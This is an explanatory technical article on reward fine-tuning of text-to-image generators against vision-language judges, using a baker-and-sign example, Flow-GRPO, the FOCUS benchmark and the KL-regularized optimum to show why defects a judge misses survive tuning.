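# How unpenalized defects persist and spread in image generators tuned against vision-language judges

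## How an image generator is tuned against a model judge

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It is usually trained in two stages. Pretraining, on a huge and loosely filtered collection of captioned images, teaches it broadly what things look like. Post-training, which is much shorter, then narrows its output toward pictures that people would want.

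Reward fine-tuning is a common form of that second stage. The generator produces images, a second model (the judge) gives each image a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that later images score higher. The base model is the generator before this tuning.

The judge is a model mainly because people are too slow. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) ran training for up to 1,000 rounds with 432 pairs of images in each, or some 860,000 scored images. One of them took the judge's place and compared 3,200 pairs by hand in four hours. A model judge is fast enough, but it only approximates what developers want. Nobody can write "beautiful" or "well composed" as a formula, so developers optimize measurable stand-ins, and an error that the stand-in does not register can survive the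 tuning.

Given the prompt "a baker holding five loaves under a sign that reads BAKERY", an image generator can draw four loaves or six, give the baker's hand an extra finger or a thumb that merges with the crust, or misspell the sign as BAKRY. A picture may contain any one of these errors and be fine otherwise. Catching them takes counting, knowledge of anatomy and spelling, which are quite different skills.

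### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. Both start with random noise and turn it into an image in small steps.

A flow model learns this from spoiled pictures. During pretraining, the algorithm takes a real image $x_0$ and an image of pure noise $x_1$, and blends them in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

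The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption, and predicts the velocity, $x_1 - x_0$, which is the direction from the clean image to the noise. After enough examples, it can estimate the direction to a plausible clean image from any half-noisy image and any prompt. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t=1$ with fresh noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in many of the experiments, takes 40 such steps by default. The early, very noisy steps determine the layout and the late ones fill in detail, so in the baker picture the pose and the pile of bread presumably take shape well before the strokes of the letters.

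The starting noise is the only source of chance in this process. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, write the finished image as a fixed function of that noise and the prompt, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Changing the noise (in practice, using a different "seed" for the random number generator) gives a different picture, which may be right where the last one was wrong.

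Whether an image matches its prompt depends heavily on the random seed. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each prompt in GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colors and positions. On the counting prompts, only 55% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images were correct, but for 99% of those prompts at least one of the 32 seeds gave a correct image. Reward fine-tuning uses this variation by identifying the better images that the generator already produces some of the time and making them more common.

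### Three kinds of judge

A preference model predicts which of two pictures people would choose. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained one on 1.17 million comparisons. For most of the data, between 9 and 19 annotators looked at each pair of images for the same prompt and picked one, going by its looks, its match to the prompt and its overall coherence. The judge itself is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text together, with a few extra layers that output a number $r$. Preference models of this type turn the numbers for two images into a probability that people prefer the first:

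$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

HPSv3 also predicts a spread around each score, to allow for annotators who disagree or make mistakes. It still ends up with a single score for the whole image, which combines the light on the bread, the baker's smile, the loaves, the fingers and the sign.

A prompted vision-language model needs no such training, because developers can simply put a question to it. McAllister and colleagues showed each image to a model named Qwen2.5-VL with the text "Does this image match the caption "..."? Answer Yes or No." Before such a model produces a word, it assigns a raw score to every possible next word, and the reward comes from the gap between two of them:

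$$R = 100 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})$$

An even balance between the answers gives 50, and a confident yes comes close to 100.

Asking one question about a whole caption gives only a coarse score, and two refinements are now common. The first is a checklist. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. A vision-language model answers them for each image, and the reward is the share answered yes. For the baker, the questions might be whether there are exactly five loaves and whether the sign reads BAKERY. The second refinement is to train the vision-language model to grade images. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, fine-tuned judges on human marks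 from 1 to 5 and used the probability-weighted average as the reward, so a judge that gives 4 and 5 equal probability returns 4.5. The basic idea of using a vision-language model to compute the reward is older than either refinement. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, had a vision-language model describe each image and then rewarded the similarity between the description and the prompt.

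Narrow tools measure one thing. An object detector finds and counts objects, and a text reader transcribes the letters in a picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned the output of such tools into rewards with two short formulas:

$$R_{\text{count}} = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{text}} = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{edits}}}{N_{\text{letters}}},\ 0\right)$$

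Here $N_{\text{edits}}$ is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the drawn text into the requested text. An image with four of the five requested loaves earns 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for the count. If its sign reads BAKRY instead of BAKERY, one of six letters is missing, and the text earns about 0.83. Errors in the baker's fingers don't affect either score.

### One round of group-relative training

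Liu and colleagues' paper Flow-GRPO introduced a training method of the same name, which much later work builds on. The method adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a technique from language models, to flow models. GRPO compares each output with others for the same prompt.

To make some images more likely, the algorithm needs their current probability, which the ordinary sampler doesn't provide because only its starting point is random. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little noise at every sampling step during training, and correct for it so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve. The network sets the curve's center and the designer fixes its width, so the algorithm can compute the probability of each step exactly. This builds on work by Black and colleagues, who in 2023 treated image generation as a chain of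 decisions with a single reward at the end.

A round begins with 24 images for one prompt, each from different noise. To save time the sampler takes only 10 steps for each; the images are rougher, but good enough to rank. The judge scores all 24. The algorithm then converts each reward $R_i$ into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

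Suppose a group has only four images of the baker and the judge is the loaf counter. The images show five, four, six and three loaves, so they earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The image with five loaves gets an advantage of about +1.4, the images with four and six get zero, and the image with three gets about −1.4.

At the end of the round, the algorithm changes the network's weights to make the steps that led to above-average images more probable and the steps that led to below-average images less probable. It counts a change in any step's probability only up to a set limit, which keeps a single round from changing the network too much. The updated generator then produces new images for the next round.

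The algorithm assigns one advantage to the whole image and applies it equally to every step that produced the image, so it cannot credit the loaves separately from the rest of the picture.

Only score differences within a group affect training. If the judge raised every score by the same amount, the advantages would not change. A group whose images all score alike provides no training signal, so developers screen out prompts that produce such groups beforehand. Xu and colleagues, for example, kept only prompts for which the gap between the best and worst reward exceeded a threshold.

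Many recipes use several judges at once. In theirs, Xu and colleagues compute an advantage for each judge separately and then take a weighted sum:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}$$

Without the separate scaling, a judge that scores from 0 to 100 would far outweigh one that scores from 1 to 5. The developer chooses the weights $w_k$. Xu and colleagues vary them by type of prompt, giving the judge of faces and bodies more weight for portraits.

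### The objective

Over many rounds, training pursues the following goal, where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of images from the tuned generator and $p_{\text{base}}$ that of the base model:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{image}, \text{prompt})\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the judge's average score over all prompts and all starting noise. It pushes the generator toward whatever the judge scores highly. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. In a flow model, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the tuned network and the base model, with a weight for each step. The number $\beta$ sets the strength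 of the penalty. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base model almost unchanged, while at $\beta = 0$ only the score counts. Because the penalty depends only on the distance from the base model, it penalizes an improvement as much as an equally large change for the worse.

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.04 for counting and lettering and at 0.01 for a preference model, and they also ran the training without the penalty. With GenEval's detector as judge, the tuned generator scored 95% either way. But a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 for the base model to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. With the preference model as judge, image quality held up without the penalty, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. McAllister and colleagues switched the penalty off in their main experiments because it can hide differences between the training algorithms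 they wanted to compare.

### Other ways to use a judge

Group-relative training has several alternatives. If the judge is a neural network, developers can use reward gradients. They calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, then work backward from that to adjust the generator's weights. Training on preference pairs, as in Diffusion-DPO, needs no separate judge and adjusts the generator directly, using pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and the video models HunyuanVideo and Wan among the industrial systems that have adopted either preference-pair training or learning from human feedback more broadly.

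Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n images for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 this way, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same reward model for both selection and training. Zhang and Liu found that picking the best of 8 images from the base model recovered 90% of the gain from Flow-GRPO training on five of GenEval's six skills, including counting. On the sixth, the position of one object relative to another, it recovered only 41%, so training there had added something that selection could not find. Selection also takes n times as much computing for every picture a user requests, whereas training is done once.

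### Practice in late 2026

Recent technical reports describe tuning methods that compare images within a group but differ in how they then update the model. Xu and colleagues tuned Qwen-Image-2.0 with a GRPO-based method. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to tune the open models FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, and Tencent's WeChat Vision team used it for *WeLM-Image* (2026). DiffusionNFT also scores a group of images per prompt (24 in the work of Ban and colleagues). It then adds noise back to the finished images and trains the model's predicted velocity toward the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones, so it doesn't need to compute step-by-step probabilities.

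People prefer these tuned models to the untuned versions on average. On the Arena leaderboard, where users choose between two anonymous images, tuning raised Qwen-Image-2.0 from 1115 to 1193 points and FLUX.2 [dev] from about 1133 to 1202. Ideogram 4, which started higher, gained about 20 points.

None of the three teams relies on a single judge. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes the same division of labor across the field, with preference models for general quality and specialized rewards for matters such as typography. The teams differ in how they would cover the baker's three possible errors:

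| Tuned model | Number of loaves | Hand | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL (Xu and colleagues) | Alignment judge, which ranks object presence and count first | Portrait judge, which checks for wrong finger counts | Alignment judge, with more weight on typography prompts |
| FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4 (Ban and colleagues) | Yes/no checklist | No dedicated judge; the preference model scores the whole image | Yes/no checklist; also a detector of garbled text (FLUX.2) or a text reader (Ideogram 4) |
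| WeLM-Image (*WeLM-Image*) | List of criteria drawn up for each prompt | Detector of deformed structures, part of the aesthetic judge | Text-rendering judge with a model trained on malformed characters |

Multiple rewards are not always independent. Ban and colleagues built their preference model on Qwen3.6-27B, and the same network answers their checklists and runs their detectors. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned all their text-to-image judges from Qwen models.

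## When a defect goes unpenalized

A judge assigned to check for an error may not lower the score when the error appears. The alignment judge for Qwen-Image-2.0 should catch a wrong number of loaves, but if the prompt asks for five and the judge scores four just as highly, nothing in the tuning favors five. Developers have to measure how much an error lowers the score to know whether the judge penalizes it.

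### The penalty and how to measure it

Take a picture of the baker under a sign that reads BAKRY, and repair the spelling in a copy without touching anything else. The copy is the picture's clean twin. The judge then scores both against the same prompt $c$. The penalty on the defect is the average difference over many such pairs:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x_{\text{clean}}, c) - R(x_{\text{defective}}, c)\right]$$

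If the result is positive, the judge penalizes the defect. If it is near zero, the defect is unpenalized, and repairing it does not raise the score on average. If it is negative, the judge rewards the defect. A rewarded defect is also not penalized, but it needs a separate name because tuning pushes the generator toward it.

The comparison has to use pairs of images that differ only in whether the sign is spelled correctly. A generator probably misspells long words and small signs more often than short words and large signs, and a judge may score pictures with small signs higher or lower for unrelated reasons. Comparing the average score of all misspelled signs with that of all correct ones would mix the effect of misspelling with the effect of sign size.

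Suppose a developer corrects the misspelled sign in 200 pictures. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 gives 140 of them the same score as before, raises 40 by one point and lowers 20 by one point. The average penalty for the misspelling is (40 − 20)/200 = 0.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. The judge therefore penalizes misspelling weakly, even though 70% of the scores did not change. With only 20 pictures in the same proportions, the margin of error would be about 0.24, and the developer could not tell the penalty from zero.

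A small penalty has less effect when images' scores vary widely for other reasons. Group-relative training divides rewards by their spread within a group, so a penalty of 0.1 points matters when scores for the same prompt typically differ by 0.2 points, but has very little effect when they differ by 2 points.

A defect-free twin of a flawed image is hard to make, because editing software may alter more than the defect. Researchers usually start with a good image and damage it instead. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model redraw one body region in generated pictures, and annotators kept 119 results that showed a single clear defect.

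### Where the penalty gets lost

The judge may not perceive the error. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, note that vision-language models often get counts and spatial relations wrong that people find easy, so such a judge could mistake six loaves for five. Anatomy used to be even harder for these models. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, tested 2024 judges on computer-rendered human bodies, half of which had impossible joints. GPT-4o classified 51.6% correctly, about the rate expected by chance, while a human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly. When the researchers asked the models to state the joint angles first, the models gave reasonable angles but were no better at recognizing which postures were impossible.

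More recent judges vary widely in how often they detect defects. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models directly whether an image contained a salient artifact, meaning a prominent local defect such as a mangled hand. Of 475 defective images, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99%, Claude Opus 4.6 48%, Qwen3.5-397B 33% and GPT-5.4 only 5%. The human raters flagged all of them. Small open models, which are practical for scoring hundreds of thousands of training images, did badly. The standard 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL flagged 0.4%.

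But Gemini also reported an artifact in half of the real photographs that served as controls, and Claude in none. False alarms matter because the penalty is the difference between the judge's verdicts before and after the repair. A judge that reports a defect in the baker's hand both times deducts nothing for the sixth finger. After false alarms are subtracted, the gap between defective and sound images is about 50 percentage points for Gemini and 48 for Claude. This comparison is rough because the photographs were not matched to the defective images. Gemini also identified the right defect in the right place in only 53% of the defective images. In the others, repairing the real defect might not have changed its verdict.

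A judge can also name an error without lowering the score. It might write that the sign reads BAKRY and still give the picture 5 out of 5 for a charming scene. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports two cases in mathematics grading where a judge identified the student's key mistake but still gave too many marks. Stricter instructions may help. The judge of product images in *CommerceGen-Studio* (2026) must start each score at 5 out of 10 and may go above 8 only if it explains why there is no material defect.

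Sometimes the instructions don't ask about the defect. McAllister and colleagues asked the judge whether the image matches its caption, and the baker's caption does not mention fingers, so a judge can detect all six and still correctly answer yes. Other instructions deliberately exclude defects. In *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), the prompt for an anatomy judge covers extra fingers and fingers that merge into objects, so it would catch a thumb fused with the crust. But it also tells the judge to ignore minor artifacts and background characters, to accept that a held object can hide fingers, and to pass the image if unsure. The judge would therefore pass a baker with a missing finger if a loaf could be hiding it. This leniency guards against false alarms like Gemini's, but it also leaves some defects unpenalized.

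A subtler problem is that averaging shrinks the penalty for a single defect. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) describes a judge that marks up to nine components from 0 to 3, including text rendering, and converts their mean to a scale of 0 to 100. If all nine apply and the judge deducts one mark for the sign's missing E, the overall score falls by only 3.7 points. If a judge instead has to give its overall impression as a whole number from 1 to 5, rounding may erase a small deduction entirely. Defects in hands are especially likely to escape penalty this way, since *HandEval* (2025) finds badly flawed hands in pictures whose overall quality is high. One remedy is to let a serious defect override the other marks. *The Confident Liar* (2026) describes a judge of written arguments that adds up three marks but sets the total to zero if there is a critical failure.

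Such losses can occur even when a judge generally agrees with people. The nine-component judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings, but a judge with that correlation could easily still give almost no penalty for one type of error.

Finally, a judge may have a stronger preference that outweighs the error. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built 45,400 pairs of images to test whether metrics favor typical images over correct ones. One prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat, a more typical animal, but breaks the rule about the branch. Common metrics, including preference models and prompted vision-language models, frequently scored the typical but wrong image at least as high as the correct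 one. People followed the prompt more closely. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a similar example in which a judge compared written descriptions of a photograph. The judge could identify a black laptop but still preferred the more detailed description, which called it silver.

A defect is still penalized when other features of the image outweigh the deduction. Suppose a judge adds 0.6 points for golden evening light and deducts 0.2 for a sixth finger. An image of a six-fingered baker in golden light scores 0.4 higher than one of a normal baker in gray light. But the same golden image without the extra finger would score another 0.2 higher, so the generator could raise its score by keeping the light and fixing the hand.

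The answer changes if the repair removes something the judge rewards. A judge that favors images of abundance might score six loaves above five, and then the penalty on the extra loaf could be zero or negative. Roy and colleagues' pairs cannot separate these cases because the animal changes along with the branch. Whether judges reward defects as such remains an open question, since *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that tuning with quite different reward models commonly produced artifact-prone images.

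### Fixed and random misses

A judge's average penalty for a defect can hide cases that it never penalizes. Suppose two judges each deduct one point when they detect a misspelled sign, and half the misspelled signs are small. The first judge detects half the misspellings regardless of sign size, so its average penalty is half a point for both large and small signs. The second detects every misspelling on large signs and none on small ones. Its overall average is also half a point, but misspellings on small signs go unpenalized. Developers therefore need to calculate the penalty separately for the kinds of cases in which they suspect a blind spot.

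When a judge's written verdicts vary randomly, scoring the same image and prompt several times can reveal errors that it misses only some of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a preference model like HPSv3, which always returns the same score for the same image and prompt. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the crop or the wall color, can instead test whether the model still misses the error.

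Grading in other fields offers examples of both random and systematic errors. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a judge graded four software patches that made the same effective change and gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24, which looks like chance. The overmarking in *RealMath-Eval* was systematic, because the judge was lenient whenever a solution followed a plausible path or reached the right answer. Parthasarathy and colleagues found a systematic error in the opposite direction. Their judges called anatomically possible bodies distorted when the figure was running or kicking a ball, so a correct picture of an athlete could lose points.

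The difference matters for tuning, where random misses tend to average out over many images and fixed ones do not.

### What FOCUS found

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested judges directly with a benchmark called FOCUS. For its image-generation half, they collected 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks and generated a good picture for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an edit that would introduce one specific error, and an image model made the edit. In one picture the word "Breathe" on a foggy window became "Braethe", and in another a single banana became two. Annotators compared each edited picture with the original and accepted 1,844 edits as real errors that should lower the score. They classed another 519 as harmless because those edits did not contradict the prompt.

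Four frontier models then judged the pictures. In the plain version, the judge saw one image with its prompt and gave it a score from 1 to 5. Another version asked for separate scores along named axes, such as image quality and completeness. In the pairwise version, the judge saw the original and the edited picture together and chose the better one along each axis. The table gives the percentage of edits that did not affect the judge's score or verdict:

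| Judge | Errors, plain score | Harmless edits, plain score | Errors, scores by axis | Errors, pairwise by axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 | 54.7 | 33.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 64.0 | 42.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8 | 68.3 | 46.5 | 25.9 |

With plain scoring, about half of the errors did not change the score at all. The plain prompt already included instructions to consider artifacts, anatomical errors and the correctness of objects, so poor instructions do not explain this. Adding a general scoring rubric did not help. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to catch, and more reasoning did not reliably improve the results.

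Harmless edits also often changed the judges' scores, so a changed score doesn't reliably show that a judge detected an error. Gemini's plain score changed after 54% of the errors and 45% of the harmless edits. For all four judges, errors changed the plain score only 9 to 14 percentage points more often than harmless edits did. Scoring by axis hardly widened that gap (again 9 to 14 points), so much of that method's apparent advantage may come from having more scores that can change. Pairwise comparison has a similar weakness. Harmless edits left the verdict unaffected in only 11 to 19% of cases, which Khan and colleagues attribute to a tendency to prefer one image even when both are equally good.

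These percentages count unchanged scores and ignore the size and direction of the changes, so they don't measure penalties as defined above. Errors may have moved scores further than harmless edits did. The percentages also can't show whether the misses were fixed or random. And a scale of five whole numbers hides small differences that might appear in the judge's yes/no probabilities, which McAllister and colleagues used instead.

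Even so, the plain-scoring column is the most relevant to tuning. Group-relative methods compare images with each other, but the usual judges score each image separately.

FOCUS also offers some evidence on errors that a judge mentions but doesn't penalize. Khan and colleagues used a second model to check the Gemini judge's written justifications for any mention of an error. Counting those mentions as detections improved the results only marginally, and more for single scores than for comparisons. The paper concludes that judges "often" recognize errors without lowering the score, which is a stronger claim than this measurement supports. In most of the misses, the justification mentioned no error, which suggests that perception was the larger problem for this judge.

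These results are for the judges of spring 2026. Researchers have since turned to newer models. *The Confident Liar* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *AesCanvas* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to grade written critiques of images. Neither paper tested these models on planted errors like those in FOCUS. A stronger model is also not necessarily a better judge of defects. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 caught 5% of artifacts, while the much smaller Gemma-4-31B caught 86%.

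### How preference training weakens a judge's vision

FOCUS tested general-purpose models that had received no special training as judges. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, four Stanford researchers report a serious side effect of training models on human preferences to make them better judges of pictures.

The judge scores the same image against a correct description and an incorrect one, and passes if the correct description gets the higher score. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time. Since the image is the same both times, its beauty can't influence the result. In Winoground, one of the tests, the two descriptions arrange the same things differently. CV-Count and CountBench test counting, and CV-Relation and WhatsUp test spatial relations.

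The preference model HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. The researchers also used this base model as a judge, asking it a yes/no question much like the one McAllister and colleagues asked. HPSv3 was 10 points better than the base model at predicting which images people prefer, but less accurate on most vision tests. It scored 66.9% on Winoground against the base model's 83.4%, and 62.7% on CV-Count against 70.5%. On CountBench it scored slightly higher, with 87.2% against 85.9%.

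The researchers blame the usual training data. Of two images for the same prompt, the preferred one often has nicer light and fewer artifacts as well as a closer match to the prompt. A model can therefore predict many choices correctly from looks alone, without counting anything. To see why, split the judge's score into a part $a$ that depends only on the image $x$ and a part $m$ that depends on how well the image matches the prompt $c$:

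$$R(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

When two images share a prompt, the difference between their scores contains both parts, and training can widen it by changing either.

The proposed remedy, CrossPairs, turns the comparison around. Each extra training example has one image and two descriptions, for instance a picture of five loaves with the captions "five loaves" and "four loaves". The term $a(x)$ is then identical on both sides and cancels:

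$$R(x,c_{\text{right}}) - R(x,c_{\text{wrong}}) = m(x,c_{\text{right}}) - m(x,c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The model can get such an example right only by checking the description against the picture. The researchers made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing datasets of questions about images. In the counting examples, the wrong caption is off by one. They mixed these pairs with about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs and trained a judge from a smaller model, Qwen3-2B. For comparison, they trained a second judge in the same way on the ordinary preference pairs alone.

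| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-2B before training | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human preferences | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| CV-Count | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Relation | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |

The extra pairs restored most of the model's lost visual ability without making it worse at predicting preferences, and they raised its counting performance above the original level. Its performance on CV-Relation got worse. Gentler methods, such as training fewer parts of the network or averaging the weights of the old and new models, had not solved the problem.

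These tests resemble the CrossPairs training data, so they might overstate the method's benefit. On a fairer test, which used pairs of generated images for which people had marked the one that matched the prompt better, the judge's accuracy on counting rose from 66.1% to 75.0%. The researchers also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each judge and measured the generator's accuracy on GenEval. With the judge trained on preferences alone, accuracy fell from about 46% to 39% between the 10th and 50th rounds of tuning, while with the CrossPairs judge it reached 61.5% by the 50th.

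In the baker example, the method should help most with the number of loaves. The datasets behind CrossPairs cover counts, colors, attributes and positions, so they don't train a judge on spelling or hand anatomy. Captions rarely say how many fingers a person has, so a sixth finger can leave both the correct and the incorrect description as accurate as before.

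## Why tuning leaves an unseen defect in place

If a sixth finger does not affect the judge's score, it does not affect the training signal either. Reward fine-tuning can then improve everything that does affect the score while the generator keeps drawing the extra finger about as often as before.

### Four images of the baker

Take a group of four images for the baker prompt. Two show the shop in warm light and score 0.9, and two show it in flat light and score 0.5. One sign in each pair is misspelled, but the misspelling does not affect the score. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which gives these advantages:

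| Light | Sign | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | BAKERY | 0.9 | +1 |
| Warm | BAKRY | 0.9 | +1 |
| Flat | BAKERY | 0.5 | −1 |
| Flat | BAKRY | 0.5 | −1 |

The update makes both warm images more probable and both flat images less probable. The advantages of the two misspelled images add up to zero, as do those of the two correct ones, so this round pushes the generator toward warm light but gives it no training signal about spelling. If the judge deducted just 0.1 for a misspelled sign, the scores would be 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the advantages of the misspelled images would add up to about −0.5.

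The misspellings will not always be split evenly between the warm and flat images. If both appear in the warm images, each of those images gets an advantage of +1, and the update makes misspelling more likely even though the judge never detected it. If both appear in the flat images, the update makes misspelling less likely. Of the six equally likely ways two misspellings can fall among four images, one puts both in the warm pair, one puts both in the flat pair, and four split them, so the average effect on misspelling is zero.

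Chance has less effect in larger groups. The mean advantage of the misspelled images typically differs from zero by about 0.58 in a group of four images with two misspelled, but by only 0.21 in a group of 24 with twelve misspelled. Over many rounds these differences mostly cancel, although the remainder can make the defect rate drift.

A defect can survive even a judge that penalizes it if every image in the group has it. Zhang and Liu point out that if the generator gets something right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ images contains no correct example with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a long word that the generator spells correctly 5% of the time, 29% of groups of 24 would contain no correct spelling. Flow-GRPO cannot increase the variety of images to compensate, because the designer fixes the amount of noise at each sampling step.

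### How tuning changes the odds of a defect

The same conclusion follows from the objective that tuning pursues, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying the base model's probability of each image $x$ by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of $p^*$:

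$$R(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

Putting this into the objective makes $p_{\text{base}}$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the tuned generator's distribution $p$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$. The best possible generator therefore draws images from $p^*$. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, uses this argument for image generators, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier.

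To find out what happens to a defect, add up $p^*$ over all defective images and over all clean ones, and divide the first sum by the second. $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{defect})}{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{clean})} = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{defect})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{clean})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid \text{defect}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid \text{clean}\right]}$$

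Tuning multiplies the odds of a defect by the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the base model's defective images divided by the average over its clean ones. If the scores $R$ have the same distribution in both sets, this ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose 20% of the base model's images have a misspelled sign, so the odds of a misspelling are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the judge deducts 0.1 points for the misspelling, tuning with $\beta = 0.04$ multiplies the odds by $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08, and the rate falls to 2%. The rate stays at 20% if the judge deducts nothing, however much the rest of the picture improves.

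Weakening the KL penalty does not help tuning remove a defect that the judge misses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, whatever the penalty's weight $\beta$, as long as it is above zero. The paper focuses on diversity, where this means that a rare good answer stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one. In an image generator, it means that a picture with a misspelled sign stays as likely, relative to an equally scored picture with a correct sign, as it was before tuning.

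The odds of a defect can change even when its average penalty is zero, because the exponential gives high scores much more weight than low ones. Suppose all clean images score the same, while half of the defective images score $\beta$ higher and the other half $\beta$ lower. Repairing the defect doesn't change the score on average, but the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is 1.54 times as high for defective images as for clean ones, so tuning raises the defect rate from 20% to about 28%. The odds can also change if the defect tends to occur in a kind of picture that the judge scores highly.

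### When the judge detects some defects

Most real judges detect a defect only some of the time. Suppose again that 20% of the base model's images have misspelled signs, and that the judge detects 30% of the misspellings. Spelling doesn't otherwise affect the score.

If the judge always detects the same 30%, say the misspellings on large signs, the defective images fall into two groups. Tuning can suppress the detected group, which makes up 6% of all images, but it has no effect on the odds of the other 14% relative to the clean 80%. Even an unlimited penalty leaves a defect rate of

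$$\frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.80} \approx 14.9\%$$

The judge would then detect none of the surviving defects. It would have flagged 6% of the images before tuning and would flag none afterward. Going by its records, tuning would appear to have eliminated the misspellings, although about three quarters of them would remain. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of images have a defect before tuning and the judge misses a fraction $u$ of those, tuning can lower the defect rate no further than $uq/(1-q+uq)$. For a judge that misses 95% of defects, as GPT-5.4 did in the artifact test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, a base rate of 20% could fall only to 19.2% if the judge kept missing the same kinds of defects.

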